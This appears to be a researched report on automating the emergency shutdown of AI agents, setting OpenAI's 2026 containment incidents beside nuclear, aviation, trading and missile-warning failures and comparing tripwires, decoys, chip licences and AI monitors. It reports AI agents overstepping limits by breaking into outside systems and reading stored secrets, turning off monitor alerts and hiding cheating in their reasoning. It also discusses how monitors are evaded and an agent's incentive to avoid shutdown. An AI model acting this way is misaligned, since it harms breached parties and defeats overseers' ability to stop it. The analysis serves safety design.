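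| | July | September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to the alert | 11.5 days | 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the start of the stop | 5.6 hours | At least 2.5 hours |
| Share of the total time that came after the alert | 2% | About 90% |

Detection in September was about 1,100 times as fast as in July, while the time from alert to stop fell by roughly half. The comparison is loose because the September case involved a single agent and neither news report says how long someone took to acknowledge the alert. The figures for both incidents also come from OpenAI. Even so, the 15-minute alert is better evidence for the new monitoring than the retrospective test, because the monitoring was running live on behaviour nobody had prepared it for. But it is one success, and breaches the monitoring misses may never become public.

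TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls the failed system a kill switch. That is slightly misleading, since staff could still stop the run by hand and eventually did. The automatic trigger failed, and the people who were supposed to take over hesitated. If staff expect a machine to end every dangerous run, they may assume that a run still going is safe. An automatic stop that fails silently could then be worse than none. A firm can reduce this risk by telling its staff to stop a run after a severe alert, whether or not the automatic system has acted.

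Few comparable times are available for other companies. Axios mentions that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during tests, but not how long either company took to notice or respond. The known cases probably make people look slower than they are on average, because a company that stops an agent within minutes has little reason to publish a long report about it.

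The delay of two and a half hours in September seems to have done little harm. Once the agent had a working connection, it sent 18 more questions, most of them with clues from its search task. But on July 19, the agents took only slightly longer than that after the first alert to reach OpenAI's 956 stored secrets.

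## What do industries that automate emergency stops show?

Nuclear plants, air forces and stock exchanges have had much longer than AI companies to work out how people and machines should share emergency decisions. Official investigators have examined some of their worst failures in detail. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Who decided | Time available | Cost of a false alarm | What happened |
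|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem reactor, 1983 | A machine, then operators when it failed | Seconds | Days of lost electricity | Operators shut the reactor down by hand |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance, since 2014 | A machine | A second or less | A spoiled manoeuvre | The system has saved at least 12 pilots |
| Knight Capital, a stockbroker, 2012 | People, with no automatic stop | Minutes | Some lost trading | The firm lost over $460 million |
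| Three Mile Island reactor, 1979 | A machine started the cooling, and operators cut it back | About two hours | Too much water in the system | The core suffered severe damage |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | A machine, against the pilots | Seconds | A dive towards the ground | 346 people died |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | A duty officer | Minutes | Possibly a nuclear war | He correctly reported a false alarm |

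### Half an hour without operators

A nuclear reactor trips automatically when a measurement such as pressure or water level crosses a preset limit. Control rods then drop into the core and halt the chain reaction.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, that a nuclear plant should keep itself safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without help from its operators. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. The 30-minute figure is a design rule that ONR did not derive from measurements of how long operators need.

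During that half hour, operators may start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly. ONR accepts a shorter time for some simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already paying attention, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always responds to them by stopping the crane.

In a nuclear plant, the machine acts first and people then have half an hour to understand what happened. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts reverses this order, putting the half hour before the action.

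*Item B-17*, a 1982 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review of which safety actions to automate, assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands. It assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. NRC staff described the uncertainties in their analysis as very large. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without requiring any new automation, because plants had since improved their training and emergency procedures.

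False alarms in a nuclear plant are expensive. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade website's count based on NRC reports, lists 779 emergency shutdowns, or trips, at US reactors since 2011. Operators started 315 of them. Over the last five years, reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to full power. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would lose about $13 million in that time. The average probably overstates the cost of a false alarm, because it includes trips after real faults that needed repair. But the accident at Three Mile Island cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, so by the earlier cost formula, a trip is worthwhile even if the chance of such an accident is only about 1%.

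Engineers can reduce both false alarms and misses by using several sensors. A common design has four and shuts the system down when any two detect danger. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm 1% of the time and misses a real danger 1% of the time, the group gives a false alarm about 0.06% of the time and misses about one real danger in 250,000.

### Two breakers with the same fault

Backup parts in an automatic stop add less protection if they can fail together. On February 22, 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey received a valid signal to shut down, but neither of its two trip breakers opened, although either one would have been enough. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a paper from the NRC, describes this as the first such failure at a US commercial reactor. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Investigators looked into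 why the operators had stepped in but missed the failure of the automatic stop, so the plant restarted with it still broken. On February 25 it failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down by hand.

The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to worn parts and improper maintenance in both breakers. The manual trip worked because it also activated a second device on each breaker, which the automatic signal did not reach. The NRC then required plants of this kind to connect the automatic signal to both devices and to test each one separately.

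The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of the risk, shows how little protection a similar backup may add. Its standard model gives the first breaker a 0.15% chance of failing, but if the first fails, the second has a 19% chance of failing. Both therefore fail about once in 3,500 demands. If the breakers were independent, that would happen about once in 440,000.

The same model assumes a 10% chance that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand, yet they still reduce the combined failure rate to about one in 35,000. They help mainly because the fault in the breakers doesn't affect them. Similarly, an engineer can end an AI agent's run when the program that should have ended it has crashed. Salem's operators also knew that stopping the reactor was their job, which may partly explain why they needed seconds and OpenAI's staff needed hours.

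### A jet that waits until the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The F-16's older system only gave a warning to pull up, which could not help an unconscious pilot. A former pilot writing for SOFREP, a military news site, recalls that the warnings usually came late and were sometimes false.

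The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts a jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the jet upright, and pulls up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

Air Force Magazine reports that in its first save, the system pulled a jet out of a steep attack dive split seconds before impact. Acting this late helps to distinguish real emergencies from deliberate low flying, because a pilot in control would normally have pulled up by then. The system therefore seldom interrupts a pilot who is in control. If it does, the pilot loses an attack run, and Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system.

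The Air Force tested the system before relying on it, and Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent of each other and resembled those in service, the true failure rate is very probably below 1 in 550.

### Pauses on the stock market, and a firm without one

US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It applies whether or not a fall is justified. People have 15 minutes to think, and they can resume selling afterwards if the fall was justified.

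Even a very short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic rule stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, sooner than any person could have decided to. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

Knight Capital had no automatic stop on the system that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders. On August 1, 2012, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

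In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but they didn't usually read such messages. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the screen they were watching didn't display the limit or raise an alarm. Knight also had no procedures for such an incident, so its engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them.

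Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they passed $2 million within a second and $100 million within a minute. Ordinary trading might sometimes have triggered a stop at $2 million, but a stop at $100 million would have been hard to trigger by mistake. If the loss was proportional to the positions, the $100 million stop would have cut it to roughly $7 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, according to an SEC footnote, but the system that built up these positions did not.

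An automatic stop can also change the behaviour it is meant to control. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on its first day and again three days later, within half an hour of the opening. Regulators then suspended it, partly because traders seemed to be rushing to sell before the next halt. Because the two limits were so close together, traders had a strong reason to sell quickly after the first pause.

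### Operators who turned off the right machine

The automatic shutdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania worked on March 28, 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators failed, and eight seconds later the reactor shut down. But a reactor still produces about 6% of its heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling. A relief valve then stuck open and let the cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve no longer had power, and the operators thought this meant it had closed.

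About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. Two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The system was losing water, but the level in one tank was rising, and he had been trained to keep the system from filling up completely. Steam forming near the core soon pushed that level still higher. By then more than a hundred alarms had gone off or were about to, and one operator later said that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

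The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Investigators concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Little radiation reached the public, but the reactor was damaged beyond repair.

The accident is good evidence for the British rule against letting operators turn off a working safety system in the first half hour. These operators did so in less than five minutes because they were following their training, not because they were careless. A simple instruction to trust the machine would not have been enough, because another part of the machine gave them false information about the valve.

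The industry also had an earlier warning. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the same kind of pumps during a similar fault. That reactor was running at only 9% power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo about what could happen at full power, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's staff similarly failed to pass on what one team had seen in May.

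### Pilots who could not turn off the wrong one

MCAS, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply and might stall. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Like an automated emergency stop, MCAS acted to prevent a danger without waiting for a human to decide.

On October 29, 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that MCAS used.

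Boeing told pilots about that remedy after the crash, but it did not save Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019. The crew switched off the motor but were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to back up its automation without good evidence that they could react in time. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it.

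How easily people should be able to overrule an automatic system depends on how much harm the system does when it acts wrongly. Cooling water that a reactor doesn't need is a nuisance, so it should have been harder for the operators at Three Mile Island to overrule the machine. The pilots of the 737 MAX needed an easier way to overrule theirs, because pushing down the nose of a low-flying aircraft that isn't stalling can kill everyone on board.

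Mistakenly pausing an AI agent usually does little harm, like the unneeded water, so a firm can make an automatic pause hard to lift for the first half hour. It shouldn't do so if the agent controls something that people depend on from minute to minute, such as a power grid.

### The missile warning of 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

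Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellite computer's program used none of this reasoning. An engineer who phones a colleague about an agent's permissions brings in the same kind of outside knowledge.

Petrov's story is weaker evidence that a person must keep such decisions than people often claim. Much of it comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he put the odds that the warning was real at about even, and he became famous because he guessed right. He also did not control any missiles. Other officers and political leaders would have had to order a launch, and they might have doubted the warning too.

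The comparison with AI is weaker still, because the Soviet chain ended in a decision about whether to attack. A nuclear strike can't be undone, so acting on a false alarm could have been as disastrous as missing a real attack, and waiting was safer while the evidence was doubtful. With most AI agents, stopping is safer because it is easier to reverse. Always choosing the more reversible option when the evidence is doubtful would have led to the same decision Petrov made in 1983, and it would also lead to pausing an AI agent that seems suspicious.

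### Do the same conditions hold for AI agents?

The successful automatic stops respond to a danger that instruments can measure, and they put the machine into a state that engineers know to be safe. Their sensors don't all fail together, and their owners test the stops often. The reactor or aircraft doesn't try to defeat them. AI agents meet some of these conditions much better than others.

Some dangers are easy to measure. A program can count an agent's spending, its logins to other servers or its connections to the internet as reliably as Knight could have counted dollars. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so an automatic stop that detected the connection and ended the runs would have prevented that break-in. But a count can't show whether an agent's advice is subtly dishonest, so any measurement is only a rough substitute for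 that danger.

AI agents mostly meet the condition of having a known safe state. In one respect they are easier to stop safely than reactors, because a frozen process produces no equivalent of the heat that destroyed the core at Three Mile Island after the reactor shut down. The closest parallel is the leftover job on the second server in the server case. But an agent that runs a service for other people may have no safe state, because cutting off the service is itself harmful.

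Independent sensors are harder to provide for AI agents. An altimeter reading doesn't depend on what the pilot writes in his report, but much of the evidence about an agent comes from logs on computers that the agent uses. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A firm can get better evidence from equipment that the agent can't reach, such as a separate device that records network traffic. Adding detectors helps less if they were all trained on the same examples, since they may miss the same problems, much as Salem's breakers shared a maintenance fault.

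An AI developer could test the mechanism that halts a system far more often than the Air Force tested Auto GCAS, because ending a trial run costs almost nothing and endangers no pilot. Frequent tests might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before it failed on September 20. Testing whether a stop triggers at the right moment is much harder. The F-16 faces the same danger of hitting the ground in service as it did in testing, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may misbehave in ways that no test included.

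AI agents most clearly fail the last condition because, unlike water pressure, they can look for gaps in a safeguard. After OpenAI closed the agents' route to the internet in July, later agents found another within hours of the restart. They may have been pursuing their assigned test and not trying to avoid shutdown, but a restriction fails either way if the agent finds a way around it. The traders in China did not want to break the market's stop either, but they still behaved differently because they knew where it was.

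The Air Force could infer from 1,670 successful pull-ups that the next one would probably work, because mountains don't change in response to earlier pull-ups. An AI agent that has met a limit before, in training or in other agents' notes, may behave differently the next time. A long record of successful stops is then much weaker evidence that the next one will work.

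## How could the shutdown decision for AI be automated?

A firm that automates the trigger decision has to choose what evidence the machine will use and how far to trust it to interpret that evidence. The table starts with the designs that rely least on the machine's judgement.

| Design | Input | Trigger | Action | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-limit trip | A count or measurement | The number crosses a limit | Ends or pauses the run | The harm doesn't affect the number |
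| Tripwire | Hidden tests and decoys | The agent fails a test or touches a decoy | Shuts the agent down | The agent recognises the test |
| Simplex design | The state of a robot, aircraft or other machine | A simple backup could soon no longer rescue it | The backup takes over | No simple backup can do the job |
| Dead man's switch | A regular signal from a person | The signal stops | Halts the machine | The signal continues, but nobody is paying attention |
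| Chip licence | An authorisation to compute | The authorisation expires | The chip stops working | The licensing service breaks down |
| AI monitor | The agent's actions and reasoning | The monitor judges them dangerous | Pauses or ends the run | The monitor misjudges them |

### Limits, decoys and backup controllers

For a fixed-limit trip on logins to forbidden servers, the obvious limit is zero. A spending limit is harder to choose because healthy runs vary, so a firm would probably set it above the spending in nearly all past runs. If the firm sets 20 limits on unrelated quantities, and each stops only 1 healthy run in 1,000, about 2% of healthy runs will cross at least one. That is about 2,000 false alarms in 100,000 runs, twice as many as the monitor in the earlier example raised. Fixed limits therefore work best in small numbers, on things that a healthy agent has no reason to do.

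The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related device, the tripwire, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A tripwire runs tests on an AI system, possibly hidden ones, and shuts it down at signs of dangerous activity. In a simple version, a firm could store a decoy, such as a fake password that no task needs, and stop any run that reads it. False alarms would be rare because an agent would have to search for passwords to find the decoy. OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets on July 19, and a single decoy among them could have ended those runs without anyone interpreting an alert.

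A tripwire, such as a decoy password, catches only the behaviour it was built to detect, and an agent that recognises the decoy can leave it alone. If a team retrains the agent before restarting it, until it no longer sets off the tripwire, the agent may have learned only to avoid passwords that look like decoys and may still look for others.

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, replaces a faulty controller instead of just switching it off. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller runs the machine while a third component keeps checking that the simple one could still rescue it. The third component switches to the simple controller just before a rescue would become impossible. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose backup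 controller uses the well-tested control laws of the older 747.

Suppose a neural network that nobody fully understands steers a warehouse robot, and the simple controller can only brake. The robot's top speed is v, it brakes at a rate a, and the check runs every t seconds. The brakes have to take over when the distance to the nearest wall falls to

v × t + v²/(2a)

A robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second, brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and ten distance checks a second has to brake whenever a check finds a wall within 2.2 metres. If the sensors and brakes work, no mistake by the neural network can drive the robot into a wall, so the engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. The F-16's collision-avoidance system works in much the same way, with the pilot in place of the network.

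A software agent has nothing like a braking distance for the third component to check, because nobody can calculate how many commands separate the agent from a break-in. The simple backup is still useful. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient files is dangerous unless a plain script can restore the original files at any moment. If the hospital writes and tests that script before the agent starts, a stop becomes fairly safe whatever triggers it, and the overseer has one less good reason to hesitate.

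### Permission that runs out

A default-to-stop rule shuts an AI system down whenever a person's approval is absent, even if there is no evidence of danger. Trains apply the same rule with a dead man's switch. The driver has to hold down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if he lets go. In 2003, a driver south of Sydney, Australia, died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Many modern trains therefore add a buzzer that sounds every minute or so, and brake unless the driver responds.

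People also bypass these switches for convenience. Many motorboats have a cord that cuts the engine if the driver goes overboard, and some drivers tie it to the boat instead of to themselves.

A firm could similarly require an engineer to confirm every half hour that an agent may continue. She might confirm without looking, like the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or a colleague might write a script that confirms for her. Either way, the agent would keep running unchecked. Confirming by reflex would be harder if she first had to use the logs to answer a question, such as which servers the agent had used since her last confirmation.

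The 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for the most severe alerts is close to a default-to-stop rule, because whoever wants to continue must justify doing so. It might have changed the outcome on June 27, when staff let the run continue.

But under OpenAI's stated rule, a person still has to carry out the pause, so nothing happens if the responder sleeps through the alert. In a consultant's commentary, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, Goryachev (2026) points out that the half hour is for verifying an alert, and that OpenAI had given no figure for the total time from alert to stop. On September 20, staff took about two and a half hours to end the run. A timer that paused any run nobody had cleared after 30 minutes would have paused the run about two hours sooner, assuming that OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe and that the timer worked.

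Chip licences apply the same principle to hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that need a valid licence to work, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Whoever issues the licences could then stop an AI system by not renewing them. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism.

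Shorter licences are more useful in an emergency. If a licence lasts 30 days, a decision not to renew it takes effect after 15 days on average, by which time the July break-in would have been long over. A one-hour licence would reduce the average to half an hour. But shorter licences also make harmless work more dependent on the licensing service. If the service broke down for an hour and the chips' renewal times were spread evenly, about 1 in 720 chips with 30-day licences would stop, while all chips with one-hour licences would.

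Long licences are therefore better for enforcing a decision people have already made, such as a ban on a model, than for stopping an agent during a break-in. A chip would need a faster mechanism for emergencies. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has called for real-time kill switches in hardware.

### How far has OpenAI automated the decision?

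In August, OpenAI said its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On September 2, it told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the shutdown process still relied on people at that point. OpenAI also declined to hand over the logs of the July incident, which outsiders could have used to test how well different shutdown triggers would have worked.

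By November, OpenAI had automated at least some of these decisions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an account of OpenAI's October 29 post, reports that some critical alerts can automatically pause the affected work while the investigation continues. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced on November 9, that tracks and stops research jobs.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room, in which every research job has an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which then refuses all further requests from that job. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which varies between research teams and often changes.

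Automated shutdown does not have to involve a person. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a monitoring model that either raises an alert or pauses the task itself, depending on the risk.

A job can continue to receive output for up to 35 seconds after a stop order, because the system briefly stores permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system "fails closed", meaning it refuses every request until the service is restored.

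Control Room cuts off the model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running without further output from the model. The leftover job in the server case would also keep running.

These announcements fall short of the goal OpenAI set in August, since they describe automatic stops for some alerts and not for severe issues in general. Control Room also covers only research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models its customers use. According to CIOL, the company has not disclosed how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't judge its automatic decisions.

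OpenAI's published figures do allow a rough estimate of how long a dangerous research run could continue if every stage worked as intended.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| An AI reviewer checks the agent's recent work | Up to 30 minutes between checks, a limit OpenAI is still moving towards |
| The alert reaches a person | Usually within 15 minutes |
| The person tries to establish that the alert is false | Up to 30 minutes |
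| Control Room cuts off the model | Up to 35 seconds |

The total is about 76 minutes. An automatic stop could save the 30 minutes in the third row and perhaps part of the time in the second. Saving this time matters most if the harm keeps doubling. OpenAI is also working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would shorten the total by less than 1%.

### How often do AI monitors get it wrong?

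An automatic stop is only as accurate as the monitor that triggers it. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists up to four layers in OpenAI's monitoring, and NDTV Profit describes each one. First, small programs called activation probes screen a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, erring on the side of false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an AI investigator reconstructs the events. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the agent's records with outside evidence such as network logs.

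Checking runs in layers can make automatic stops much less disruptive. Suppose that a first layer flags 99% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, and that a second layer confirms the flag for 95% of the dangerous runs it receives and 1% of the safe ones. If 100 runs in 100,000 are dangerous, the two layers together stop 94 dangerous runs and about 100 safe ones. Nearly half of the stops are justified, compared with 8.7% of the single monitor's alerts in the earlier example.

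This calculation assumes that a safe run the first layer wrongly flags is no more likely than any other safe run to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is optimistic if both layers read the same text. A login with undocumented permission, like the one in the server case, would probably look like a break-in to both. Network logs help more because they come from a different source, though they wouldn't show that a colleague had approved the login.

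A firm also has to find out what the first layer misses. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes for further review. If the probes miss 20 dangerous runs, this check will pick up only one on average, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many the probes miss. Frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

The best available test of a monitor against deliberate attacks gives much worse error rates than the invented ones above. According to Axios's account of Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put 40 simulated attacks through its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time and never caught 20, so it must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each. On an average pass, it therefore caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. Axios gives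 the detection rate as 50%, apparently counting every attack caught at least once.

The repeated trials also show that running the same monitor again adds little, because it tends to miss the same attacks. If a monitor caught each attack 35% of the time at random, it would miss a given attack ten times in a row only about 1% of the time. Out of 40 attacks, it would probably miss at most one or so in all ten trials, but Anthropic's monitor missed 20.

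Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these figures don't show how well a monitor would catch an agent that goes out of bounds without planning an attack. Newer monitors may do better. The classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Claude Code had the easier task of judging single commands, but a dangerous agent may spread its work over many steps that each look harmless. After one model repeatedly evaded its restrictions, OpenAI began monitoring its whole sequence of actions, with automatic pauses that call in a person, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*.

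Outsiders can find faults that a company's own tests miss. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

A monitor or its owner can also detect an action but rate it as less serious than it is. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI reported that new safeguards caught considerably more of a model's misaligned actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. That is very close to the 2:10 login in the server case. A fixed limit on login attempts would have caught it, which is a good reason to keep simple trips as a backup to a sophisticated monitor.

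Monitors that read an agent's reasoning depend on that reasoning being readable and honest. A September 9 letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company's changes had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "even less auditable and more prone to deception". The letter is secondhand evidence, but OpenAI has acknowledged part of the problem. According to NDTV Profit, the company has observed agents that kept cheating on their tasks while their reasoning concealed it. In October, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts from an internal monitor, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

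Lowering an agent's reward for misconduct that shows up in its reasoning can train it to hide the misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags part of a training run. Automatic stops could undermine this policy. If an agent earns nothing after a monitor stops it, training may favour agents whose reasoning doesn't trigger the monitor, much as the warehouse robot in the 2016 example learned from interruptions to stay indoors. Reserving automatic stops in training for severe cases would limit this effect, because most flagged behaviour would not be stopped.

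### Are the gains worth the false stops?

Speed is the strongest argument for automation. NDTV Profit reports that a person began reviewing the September 20 alert within three minutes, so the long delay came after the review had begun. A working automatic stop triggered by the alert would have shortened the breach from about 2 hours and 48 minutes to about 15 minutes.

The July incident is weaker evidence for full automation. In OpenAI's latest replay of the recorded behaviour, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, so a default-to-stop timer would have been enough.

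Machines also work through weekends and don't become less vigilant during a long session, as Anthropic's testers seemed to. By setting up an automatic stop, a firm commits itself in advance, before a customer is waiting or an agent has offered reasons to continue.

Consistency is a weaker argument for AI monitors than for fixed limits, which give the same result every time. Anthropic's monitoring gave different results for the same attack in 12 of 40 cases. An agent that can try repeatedly might eventually get such an attack through, so the first detection has to trigger a stop, not just a log entry.

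These gains have to be weighed against the harm of stopping a service that people depend on. After the US government's intervention in June led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone, senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that even justified interventions can do broader harm if the standards behind them are opaque or unpredictable. They were writing about decisions by officials, but users would have the same complaint about an automated monitor that withdrew a model without warning.

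A firm can reduce this harm by matching the scope of an automatic shutdown to the strength of the evidence. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly pauses 1 in 1,000. If each pause delays a user by a minute, a thousand users lose about 17 hours a day between them. If the same monitor could shut down the whole service on the evidence of one conversation, its first false alarm would affect every user.

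OpenAI takes the narrow approach with some customers who use its most capable models. Where its system supports automatic intervention, it can pause the affected conversation and give the user information to review. OpenAI staff don't routinely see the case. This works well when an agent has misunderstood its task, because the user knows what the task was. It gives little protection when the user wanted the dangerous action or clicks "continue" without thinking.

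Attackers may also be able to trigger an automatic shutdown. Someone who can't break into a hospital's computers might still be able to make its AI system look dangerous enough for the monitor to stop it. If AI systems are set to stop whenever the authorisation service is unavailable, disabling that service would stop every system that depends on it. This would delay OpenAI's research, but it could leave a hospital without a system it needs that night.

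One defence is to require evidence that the attacker can't easily fake. Text in a document that an agent reads should not be enough to stop it, but a connection recorded in a separate network log could be. Another defence is to have a simpler system take over, as in the Simplex design. A hospital could fall back on an older program or paper forms, so that a false stop slows the work but doesn't end it.

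If automatic stops suddenly surge, it is better to alert more people while the stops continue, at least where a pause does little harm. Capping the stops, for example by requiring a person's approval after the tenth in an hour, would limit what an attacker could shut down. But it would also have left most of the agents running in July, when about 1,200 of them joined the same message board.

The last objection is that people stop paying attention once a machine makes the decisions. OpenAI's staff hesitated on September 20 when the automatic stop failed, and they may have to step in even less often as the system improves. One remedy is to extend the reviewers' drills to the whole sequence. In some drills, the automatic stop would fail and the staff would have to end the run by hand.

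Leaving the restart to people also helps, because after every automatic pause they can examine a real case while the agent is frozen and doing no further harm. In its August account, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the September breach, it resumed training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

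However, human control of the restart is of little use if the monitor is inaccurate. As with alerts, a reviewer who released every run paused by the single monitor would seldom be wrong. With the two-layer monitor, she would be wrong almost half the time and would soon find out. An inaccurate monitor also creates a long queue of paused runs and impatient customers, which may tempt the firm to automate the restart as well, for instance by letting a run resume if nobody objects within an hour. The reviewer's silence would then again count as approval, even if she was asleep.

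## Can an AI system be trusted to shut down itself or another AI?

An agent that commits a break-in can detect it at least as early as any monitor can. In the server case, the agent could have stopped itself at 2:10, before the alert, the phone calls and the half-hour review. Self-shutdown would also cover computers that nobody monitors.

But the agent logged in to the second server because it judged that this was a good way to finish the tests. The mistake that led it to use the password would probably also lead it to carry on. Suppose it notices 95% of its ordinary errors, such as a crashed tool, but only 10% of the errors that come from a wrong idea of what it may do. If nine in ten errors are ordinary, it stops itself 86.5% of the time. That rate may look good to the firm, but the agent still carries on after 90% of the errors that the switch is meant for.

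Even an agent with sound judgement can have a reason to keep running. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent achieves almost nothing once it is off, so staying on helps with nearly any goal.

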